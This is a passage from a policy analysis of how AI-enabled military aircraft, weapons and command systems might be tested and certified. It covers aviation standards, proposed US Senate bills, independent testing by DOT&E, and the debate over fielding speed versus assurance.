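Structural coverage then shows whether tests based on those requirements have exercised the code. At level C, tests must run every statement. At level B, each decision must also come out both ways. At level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose an autopilot turns a drone back if it has left its area or lost its radio link, provided that the navigation system is working. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

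| Left its area | Lost its link | Navigation working | Turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

The top two rows differ only in leaving the area, the second and third only in the radio link, and the first and last only in navigation. In each pair, that one difference changes the result. If some code never runs during the tests, the engineers have either missed a test or written code with no purpose.

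### Why neural networks fit badly

As Kuhn and colleagues argued, running all of a neural network's code during testing reveals little about its behaviour. The code mostly repeats the same few arithmetic operations with different learned numbers, so processing a single photograph of an empty road can run nearly all of it.

Traceability is also a problem, because engineers can trace a requirement such as "find trucks from 300 metres" to the network as a whole, but not to particular numbers inside it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that the machine develops the low-level design itself, so nobody can trace that design directly to what the function is for. Their joint committee had described the problem in 2021 in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyses why engineers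 could not reliably use the existing standards for AI.

The committee's answer is a new standard, ED-324, also called ARP6983. It draws a boundary around the model and the software that prepares its data, and treats everything inside as one "machine learning constituent". Ordinary traceability applies down to that boundary, and inside it developers have to provide evidence about the data, the training process and the model's performance. Nobody can explain every number in the model, so the certificate depends much more on whether the data represent the aircraft's real operations, which makes distribution shift part of certification.

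The draft limits this approach to supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for a component if their hazard analysis calls for level A or B. Its first edition does not cover cybersecurity or human factors.

Progress has been slow. The committee started in 2019, and a first ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. It then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In December, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

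The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also been writing guidance, including a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, much like an operating envelope. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA does not regulate military aircraft, but European forces could adopt its methods.

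The draft aviation standard would not cover the agents that flew the X-62A, because they learned by reinforcement and because a mistake close to another jet could destroy both aircraft. Designers may be able to keep a supervised model within level C by adding runtime assurance built to the stricter levels. Certification would still cover only flight safety, because aviation certification has no standard for choosing targets.

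## Proposed certification regimes for AI weapons and command systems

Aviation certificates cover flight safety, and existing military rules set no maximum error rate for AI, so certifying how an armed drone chooses its targets would require a new kind of rule. Current proposals follow five designs, which differ most in what happens when the evidence is poor.

| Design | How it works | If the evidence is poor |
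|---|---|---|
| Statutory gate | By law, an independent tester must certify a weapon before units use it | Units may not use the weapon |
| Condition of purchase | A company must show that its product meets set standards | The company does not get the contract |
| Expert-reviewed assurance case | Developers argue that a use is acceptable, and specialists look for flaws | The developers must improve the argument or narrow the use |
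| Widening licence | A weapon starts with few permitted tasks and earns more | The weapon keeps its narrow permissions |
| Shared international practice | States agree on how to test and apply the practices at home | Other states can object |

### Senator Kelly's gate

US Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in June 2026. The bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding certain autonomous weapons until DOT&E, the independent overseer of operational testing, certifies that they allow "ultimate human responsibility" and that tests have shown them to be secure, safe and reliable enough to meet the Pentagon's standards. The first condition means that a commander or operator understands the setting in which the weapon works, can supervise or stop it where the design allows, and can keep its use lawful.

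For each review, an independent red team would try to manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and broken communications. The bill does not specify how much time or access the team gets, or what result would count as a failure. The 2024 manual on testing AI has the same weakness.

Kelly's bill would require testers to repeat their work after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. This would close a gap in Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review only when someone modifies the weapon. If the enemy began hiding trucks under nets, the bill could force a retest even if the software had not changed. But the bill does not define "significant", so a programme manager and a tester could disagree about whether retraining a recogniser counts as a significant update.

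DOT&E would have 18 months to publish standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and the performance of people and machines together. The ban on uncertified weapons has no such delay, so DOT&E would have to certify weapons for up to 18 months before its own AI standards existed.

The certification requirement also covers less than the bill's title suggests. It applies to weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches may fall outside it, although the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon includes such a drone. Command software that only recommends targets would not need a certificate, and the bill's design rules apply to it only "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill provides no emergency waiver for weapons that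 do need a certificate, whereas the directive does.

### A repository for incidents

Kelly's bill would also create a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and other military AI. Units would report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, near misses, breakdowns between operators and machines, and every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

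Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a supervised drone selects the wrong vehicle once in 200 engagements and its operator stops nine in ten of those attacks. Over 10,000 engagements, the repository would receive about 50 reports of wrong selections, five of which led to strikes. Engineers could look for patterns in those 50 reports long before they had enough strikes to study.

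To calculate a failure rate, analysts would also need to know how often units used the system. Fifty wrong selections would be a rate of 0.5 per cent over 10,000 engagements and 5 per cent over 1,000. The bill requires incident reports but does not require units to report their total use, so that requirement would have to be added.

Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to model the incident repository on aviation safety reporting where practicable. American pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. The repository would belong to the Pentagon itself, but the bill requires a way for operators to raise concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. Congress would receive classified briefings on the incidents at least twice a year.

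### The rival bills

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding, the second time in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DOT&E would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them, but would have no power to refuse a certificate.

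A verification would remain valid for three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". A weapon that receives monthly updates could go through 36 versions in that time. Changes would still need "appropriate" testing, but DOT&E would largely decide what counts as appropriate.

The Coons-Reed bill sorts weapons into two levels, according to whether a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. This is a sensible start, but the bill does not require stricter tests for the riskier weapons. It is also unclear whether the bill covers command systems, because its reviews apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" but its exemptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

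Another exemption covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives that humans continuously supervise. The Secretary would have to notify Congress, and any of its defence committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. A comparison with the alternatives is a better standard than "sufficient confidence". But an exempt weapon would escape the bill's later reviews, even though an update could remove the advantage that justified the exemption.

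Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would keep the directive's joint reviews by three senior officials. It would require new reviews when a variant's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ" from those the officials approved. The bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost its radio link from selecting targets an operator had not already chosen. It would also narrow the exemption for supervised defensive weapons by requiring a full review of any that would fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

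| | Kelly | Coons-Reed | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | DOT&E | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Three senior officials together |
| When | Before fielding | Before prototyping or development, and before fielding | Before development and before fielding |
| What prompts a fresh look | A significant update or a changed environment | The end of three years, or a variant that is not substantially similar | A material difference from the approved weapon |

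Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the year's Senate bills and finds that the HALO Act has the most comprehensive testing rules, including tests with a realistic civilian presence. It also describes a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin that comes closest to setting a pass mark, by requiring proof that an AI system for using force makes no more errors than trained human operators. If operators attacked the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of trials, the system would need 149 trials without an error to show at 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. Testers would first have to measure the human error rate under the same conditions, which few programmes have done.

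### Where the defence bill stands

Congress usually settles such matters in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and that the Republican majority accepted the language. The draft also borrows substantially from Kelly's bill, including an incident repository. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. On testing, however, the committee kept the existing review process and gave DOT&E the duty set out in the Coons-Reed bill.

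The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June, after politically charged debates about the Iran war and other subjects (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Liang describes it as sparer than the Senate draft. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the Pentagon.

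Both chambers released new versions of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December 2026, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they had not resolved all their differences. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) explains that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government. The certification duties were therefore still proposals. The Senate committee's language will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

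The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a "test and evaluation repository". The House Armed Services Committee described it in its June bill as a record of places that can test weapons, such as university laboratories and company ranges. Despite its name, the repository is largely unrelated to Kelly's idea.

### Certification before purchase

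Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that AI systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. ARI argues that companies choose the training data and test conditions long before a soldier receives the system. Even a careful operator can't fill a gap in that data in the field.

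Each certified system would come with a model card, like those the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses. The card would list the training data and its known gaps, the operating envelope, the failures testers found and the conditions in which performance is expected to fall. It would also name uses for which the system is not certified. For the truck-spotting drone, the card might rule out use in snow and forests, so a brigade heading north would know it had no evidence that the drone would work there.

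Certification at purchase works best for products that already exist, such as a language model that the Pentagon wants for a command system. When an army commissions a new drone, bidders can offer only a prototype. Certification would therefore screen out some bad products early but could not replace tests of the finished weapon. ARI also does not specify a certifying authority or pass marks.

ARI also wants a law that gives people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences that must react at once would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation and benefit little from having more than about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the figures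 may not apply to someone trying to identify a truck in a blurred image.

ARI's own account of the Patriot system weakens the case for a five-second minimum. ARI says the operators had less than ten seconds before Patriot shot down the British Tornado (the British inquiry says about a minute), and that this was too short to override the machine. By that reasoning, five seconds is also too short. ARI concedes that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and clear displays.

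Such a rule would add little delay. Just Security cites a sworn statement in which the Pentagon's AI chief said that software including xAI's chatbot Grok had helped direct over 2,000 munitions at as many targets in 96 hours. At five seconds each, 2,000 targets would take one person less than three of those 96 hours. But nobody could check the intelligence behind a target in five seconds.

### An assurance case reviewed by experts

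Under the British safety-case system, reviewers are already relied on to find weak steps in a developer's safety argument. For AI, the hard part is knowing which functions of a complicated weapon that argument must cover.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose a method that could help with certification, although they do not present it as a certification regime. They wrote the paper for an expert series linked to a Dutch government initiative, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), but it does not represent the commission's views. They argue that "autonomous weapons" is a poor category, because designers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon and some of those functions are harmless. Far more people worry about a robot recognising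 faces than about it planning its own route. The category also excludes software that only advises people, which could still lead to more civilian deaths. They would therefore assess each capability separately, then examine how the capabilities interact.

One proposal would create two kinds of database. A public database, open to all countries, would list each capability with its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developers of each weapon would keep a separate, mostly secret database with 11 entries for each capability, covering the components, the risks at each stage from design to deployment, and what the people responsible for that stage should watch for.

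In one worked example, a weapon recognises people by face or posture. Testers would have to ask whether it can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise would defeat it. The example also shows why interactions between functions matter. A drone that combines face recognition with good navigation may be better at finding a terrorist, but a dictator could also use it to terrorise citizens. Testing the two functions separately would not reveal that risk.

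These questions would give expert reviewers a good agenda, but answering them would take a lot of work. A weapon with 20 autonomous capabilities would need 220 entries, and any of the 190 pairs of capabilities might interact. The method also has no pass mark and gives nobody the power to refuse a weapon. To turn it into certification, a government would have to appoint a panel that could refuse weapons and order new tests. Otherwise the database could become a paperwork exercise, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

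### A licence that widens

Regan and Davidovic, in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, start from a moral argument about what states owe people before a war begins:

1. A state may keep an army ready for war, because the army protects people from violent attacks on their rights.
2. It must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of unjust wars and of unjust harm during war.
3. AI weapons without rigorous testing increase both risks, because they can fail outside familiar conditions and their operators may not understand why.
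4. The state must therefore test these weapons rigorously before deploying them.

Regan and Davidovic add that the duty continues throughout a weapon's life. Testers must repeat some of the work when the weapon enters a new environment and judge when changes have in effect produced a new weapon. The duty also covers the effect on rivals. A state that boasts of a decisive advantage in AI may frighten other states into fielding untested weapons, so Regan and Davidovic want states to avoid such language and publish their testing methods.

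Regan and Davidovic's argument supports testing but doesn't establish how much is needed. A state under attack could accept every premise and still believe that more testing would cause more deaths than it prevented. Regan and Davidovic accept that armies may have to tolerate some risk of failure. They want testers to make sure that if a weapon fails, it does so without causing harm, and to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same task.

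They also endorse gradual deployment, which provides the basis for a licence. A hospital lets a trainee doctor do simple procedures under supervision and permits harder ones as the trainee shows competence. An army could similarly certify a few of a weapon's functions and add others as evidence accumulates. The armed drone might at first attack only trucks an operator has approved. Later it might choose trucks itself inside a marked area while a supervisor watched.

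The comparison with doctors is limited because a surgeon's skill in one operation carries over to similar ones, and a surgeon will usually notice an unfamiliar problem. A learned model may do well on 1,000 trucks in summer and then fail in the first snow without signalling low confidence. A licence for AI should therefore extend to new conditions only after testers have examined them, and should narrow again after retraining.

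### Shared international practice

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The experts recommend testing in conditions as close as possible to real operations, treating people and machines as one system, and checking again for hazards before a system enters a new setting. They also ask testers to pay special attention to the known limits of language models.

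The experts recommend that states publish parts of their testing processes, consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and decide what role the United Nations should have in setting standards. Until states have more experience, the experts want them to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for caution and review when a new technology's effects are unknown or disputed.

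The Chinese experts' agreement is encouraging, but they did not speak for their government. The practices also set no acceptable error rates, so two countries could follow all 22 and still accept very different weapons. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and that more than 50 states had endorsed by late 2024, has similar limits. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life but is not legally binding.

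The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles under which states should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment. They later asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible new agreement by consensus and to report to the review conference in November 2026. The treaty has no inspectors who could test a weapon, so any new duty to test would still depend on each state examining its own weapons.

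### A loitering munition under two regimes

A hypothetical loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, shows how much the choice of certification regime matters. Suppose the drone can attack without supervision and its maker issues a new recogniser every 30 days. Kelly's gate would apply if officials treated each new recogniser as a significant update.

Suppose also that DOT&E allows at most one wrong attack in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 299 trial engagements without an error, or 15 days at 20 a day. If the red team works during those 15 days and DOT&E needs another week to decide, certification takes 22 days. Units can then use the certified version for eight days before the next one arrives.

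If the red team needs two weeks after the trials end, certification takes 36 days. Testers who examine every version in turn fall six days further behind with each monthly version, and the twelfth reaches units 102 days after its release. They would do better to skip some versions. Either way, units keep fighting with an older certified version, which the enemy may have learned to defeat.

Under a widening licence, a new version of the munition could enter service after three days of regression tests, but at first it could only propose targets for an operator to approve. At 40 proposals a day across the fleet, it could reach 299 correct proposals in eight days. It could then choose its own targets under supervision. After another 299 correct choices, about 18 days into the month, it could work without supervision.

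| | Kelly's gate | Widening licence |
|---|---|---|
| What a new version may do at first | Nothing unsupervised | Propose targets to an operator |
| Where the evidence comes from | Trials and a red team | Mostly service, with an operator as the safeguard |
| Unsupervised use begins | After 22 to 36 days | After about 18 days |
| If the weapon makes an error in service | Units report it, but the certificate does not lapse automatically | The weapon loses permissions |
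| Main danger | Units use an outdated version | Unnoticed errors count as successes |

If operators notice only half of the munition's wrong choices, 299 apparently correct proposals support a reliability of only about 98 per cent instead of 99, so the munition could make twice as many wrong attacks as the army believed. Someone other than the operator should therefore check a sample of the targets afterwards.

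An army could also combine the two designs, using a licence to manage the supervised stages and requiring DOT&E's certificate before any unsupervised attack. Soldiers would get new versions quickly for tasks in which a person can still catch mistakes, and the slower independent tests would come before the most dangerous use.

### Objections to certification

Critics can object that there is no agreed standard to certify against. Just Security finds that the Senate bills give little guidance on what a successful test should show, and ARI complained that a draft of the defence bill lacked clear standards for testing and deploying advanced AI. This is a good argument against a certification requirement that takes effect before its standards exist, but a weaker one against certificates in general, because an authority can report what testers have measured even while politicians disagree about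 the limit. A commander can use a finding such as "at most one wrong attack in 100 on summer roads, at 95 per cent confidence" whatever limit Congress later sets.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because if an army announces that its drone misses trucks under nets, the enemy will cover its trucks with nets. Most of the proposals therefore separate the method from the results. Kelly's bill would require the test standards to be published but keep the incident briefings classified, while Conn and colleagues would publish general risks and keep each weapon's file secret. Regan and Davidovic suggest that outside observers could watch a weapon operate without learning its technical details.

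These measures let legislators with security clearances check the work, but they do less to reassure other countries. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell which AI model a drone carries by looking at it, and its owner can change the model overnight. So a foreign government would have to take most of a certificate on trust.

A certificate could also make people overconfident. Suppose it halves a weapon's error rate but leads commanders to use the weapon three times as often. Wrongful attacks with that weapon would rise by half. The overall effect depends on what commanders would have used instead, since the extra missions might replace strikes with less accurate weapons. An incident repository would help show when a certified error rate looks doubtful, as a rate of one in 1,000 would after five errors in 500 attacks. An authority should have to suspend the certificate when errors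 reach a level it has set in advance, which Kelly's bill does not require.

Finally, some people think certain weapons should be banned however well they perform in tests. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

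Testing can address only part of this position. If the worry is that a weapon will confuse civilians with soldiers, a low enough error rate might resolve it. But some opponents hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would, and no test result would meet that objection. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent, because a mine that always explodes when someone steps on it is reliable, and better testing would not have weakened the case for banning it.

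Opponents of a ban reply that accurate autonomous weapons could spare civilians, and that banning a category as vague as "autonomous weapons" might cover defences that navies have used for decades. Conn and colleagues share the concern about vagueness, which is one reason they prefer to examine particular capabilities. A law can combine reviews with bans, however. The Senate committee's draft sets up reviews for most autonomous weapons but forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so no test result could qualify a system for that task.

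## Who should test, and whether testing may delay fielding

The people who test a weapon for certification may want it to pass. Suppose half of all new weapons are good enough to field, and any tester would pass 95 per cent of the good ones. If a company's own testers also pass 70 per cent of the bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a weapon is good from 50 to only 58 per cent. If outside testers pass just 10 per cent of the bad ones, a pass raises it to 90 per cent. But outside testing may take longer, and soldiers may die waiting for a weapon that would have worked.

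### What makes a tester independent

A tester's independence consists of a budget that the people under test cannot cut, access to the data, the power to report bad results to somebody outside the programme, and the power to stop a system that fails. A tester can have some of these without the others. For example, the army's testers could have a protected budget but lack access to data because they need the contractor's permission to see the truck-spotting drone's raw video.

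| Tester | Who controls its budget | Access to data | Whom it can tell | Can it stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company | Full, for its own product | Customers, as far as the contract requires | It can refuse to supply the product |
| Programme office | The service that is buying the system | Whatever the contract provides | Senior purchasing officials | It can hold a system back, but its job is to deliver it |
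| Service test agency | The service | Its own trials and what the programme shares | The service's leaders | No |
| DOT&E | The Defense Secretary and Congress | Test data from all the services | The Defense Secretary and Congress | Only indirectly |

Developers know their product best and can fix a fault the same day, so nobody proposes to stop them from testing it. But they also have to sell it. Anduril had described its Altius drones as battle-ready before two crashed in Air Force tests.

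The service test agencies are further from the product but still belong to the buyer. HigherGov's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* lists a 2026 request of $13.9 million for the Air Force's operational test centre, in the same research budget that pays for developing new aircraft. The Air Force therefore funds a centre whose findings its own generals may dislike.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to address this problem. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) describes the scandals behind the decision, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. DOT&E reports to the Defense Secretary and to Congress, so a service cannot suppress DOT&E's findings. It has less power to stop a weapon. A major programme needs a DOT&E-approved test plan and must complete operational testing before full production, but officials may then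 go ahead despite a bad report. Senator Kelly's bill would give DOT&E a veto over some autonomous weapons.

### The case for fielding sooner

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, makes the strongest official case for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces in it that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying its models.

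Hegseth argues that delay is itself a risk. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers such as test requirements "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He later applied the same idea to defences against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that when a request to use such equipment is delayed or denied, officials must now record this as a "risk of inaction".

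This is a reasonable way to think about delay, and simple arithmetic shows when it favours fielding at once. Suppose a new interceptor would save two soldiers a month and testing it would take three months, so waiting would mean six deaths. There is also a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault that would kill 20 people before anyone corrected it, and testing would catch 80 per cent of such faults. Testing would then save 3.2 lives on average (0.2 × 0.8 × 20), so the army should field the interceptor now. If the fault killed 50 people instead, testing would save eight lives on average and the army should wait. If testing took one month, waiting would mean two deaths and testing would be worthwhile in both cases.

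Nobody knows the chance of a serious fault until somebody has looked for one. The risks may also fall on different people, since a delay mostly endangers the army's own soldiers, while a faulty targeting system may mostly endanger civilians, who have no say in the decision. An official who records the risk of not fielding a system should therefore also record the risk of fielding it.

Supporters of speed also argue that rivals will not wait. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors meanwhile kept fielding AI and autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. If a rival's AI works, an army that spends a year on tests may have to fight without a way to counter it. But the argument assumes that the hurried system also works, and fielding a drone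 first gives an army no advantage if the drone cannot detect trucks in snow.

Operators also learn things in real use that they cannot learn on a test range. Hegseth wants AI in their hands, with feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. The Defense Science Board (2024) accepts much of this. It found that people learn a good deal about a system's performance only after formal testing has ended, and that the gap between operational testing and training wastes time. But the board wants more testing, continuing through training and operations, so that somebody records what soldiers learn. If nobody does, an army that fields a system early accepts the danger without learning how to improve the system.

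Finally, the Pentagon itself created many of the barriers. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy in other respects, agree that removing barriers no law required was "long overdue". But a rule's origin is a poor guide to its value. Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual on testing AI are both department policy, so the Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements appears to cover most of the test rules written specifically for AI. The strategy does not specify which of them the Board should keep. It would be better to judge each rule by what fault it would catch and how many days it takes.

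Some of the conflict between testing and speed may also be unnecessary. GAO found in December 2025 that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. A fault found while engineers are still choosing a drone's camera takes much less time to fix than one found after the factory has built 500 drones.

### The case for testing first

Supporters of rapid fielding have a practical reason to care about testing before use. Kane and Chaudhry contend that operators learn to distrust a model, and then work around it, if nobody has mapped how it fails. An army gains very little by fielding such a model within a 30-day deadline. Operators may also trust the model too much, which is known as automation bias. This is more dangerous than distrust, and language models make it more likely because they produce fluent text and precise coordinates.

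To show how unreliable such models can be, Kane and Chaudhry cite the 2025 HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better. The spread of these rates is more informative than their level, because it means a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next, so somebody has to test the model on the task the staff will give it.

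They also report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators, test infrastructure or lawyers. With eight suppliers and a 30-day rule, a small group of evaluators may have several new models to examine each month. If the evaluators cannot keep up, the Pentagon will have to rely on suppliers' reports about their own products.

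Removing barriers has not guaranteed speed either. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects, although it had announced the launch of one, Agent Network, in June.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre from 2018 to 2020, sympathises with both sides. At an event in April 2025, covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he warned that fielding systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China is "risky", because troops would discover on the battlefield that the systems did not work as intended, while the enemy was also trying to counter them. But he also thought the Pentagon was poorly prepared to test software that needs updates within hours or days, and said that AI that went without updates during a war could become worse than no AI.

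### Who could test at the speed of a war

Shanahan suggested moving some testing to the fighting units. A soldier with special training, and perhaps a uniform patch to show it, would test AI at the front so that the unit didn't have to send every update back to a central facility. For the truck-spotting drone, this soldier could fly a new version over ten of the brigade's own trucks that morning and compare its results with the old version's.

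A tester within the unit has the best access to current conditions but very little independence, because the commander who wants the update also writes the tester's appraisal. Ten trucks are also too few to estimate reliability. It would be sensible to let the unit's tester reject an update or return to the previous version, but not approve a use outside the operating envelope. Every result, good or bad, would go automatically to the service's test agency, which could combine the results from 50 brigades.

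At the same event, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security worried that the Pentagon will move too slowly because it treats all AI alike, when software for personnel records needs very different tests from a weapon. A clerk can correct a mistake made by a model that drafts leave forms, so the developer's own tests and a short trial may be enough for that model. Independent testers are scarce and should spend their time on systems whose first error could kill someone.

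The 30-day rule looks less alarming for some uses than for others. Automated tests can detect within a couple of weeks whether an agent has become noticeably worse at a defined task, so they fit within the limit if testers prepare them before the new model appears. Measuring whether a command system helps an ordinary staff make better decisions can take hundreds of wargames, too many to run in 30 days. The Pentagon could therefore give planners a new model within a month for work that people can check, and keep the older, tested model for targeting.

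### Adoption and assurance in the June memorandum

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, includes both sides of this argument among its four "pillars". The adoption pillar calls for removing unnecessary barriers and making the most advanced models available "without delay". The assurance pillar calls for AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions, which is a standard most test programmes cannot meet.

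The memorandum sets some concrete requirements for assurance. It required the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October. It also required officials to plan a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. The methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn how demanding they are.

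Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. That is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum does assign responsibility for writing the methods. But it doesn't say who must apply them to a particular system before soldiers use it, or what happens if the system does badly. An official with a 30-day deadline for adoption and no deadline for assurance will probably put adoption first.

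### What the cuts did to DOT&E

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant functions hindering rapid fielding. It says the changes will save more than $300 million a year but does not estimate how much delay the office had caused. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the order could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

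DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO puts the number at 45 in January 2026, after a partial recovery. The cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare team had five of its 19.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173. Some programmes left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. With the old list, it would have been almost six.

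DOT&E's budget has so far fallen less than its staff. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in 2025 and $336.1 million enacted for 2026, but a request for $112.4 million for 2027. If Congress agrees, DOT&E's share of the Pentagon's research and testing budget will fall from about 0.16% to about 0.03%. Senator Warren's office points out that the defence law for 2026 obliges the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Her office and the Department disagree about how much that is.

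The reorganisation also damaged the other components of independence. DOT&E relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, to manage its test data, and Hegseth's order ended the contract support. GAO found that this disrupted access to the data for about two months, and that a loss of secure rooms made classified work harder. The order also left DOT&E with at most one senior executive, whereas its senior staff had previously been able to deal with the military heads of weapon programmes on more equal terms.

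Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DOT&E has also removed all its public reports from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested in their letter that the law requires an unclassified version of any restricted report. The clause they quote requires DOT&E to send that version to Congress, not to publish it online. Congress can still read the findings, but researchers and soldiers' families can no longer look them up on DOT&E's site.

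DOT&E has no powers over a weapon that is never placed on the oversight list. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, a faster way to prototype and field equipment. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Many AI systems suit such fast routes because their software changes often.

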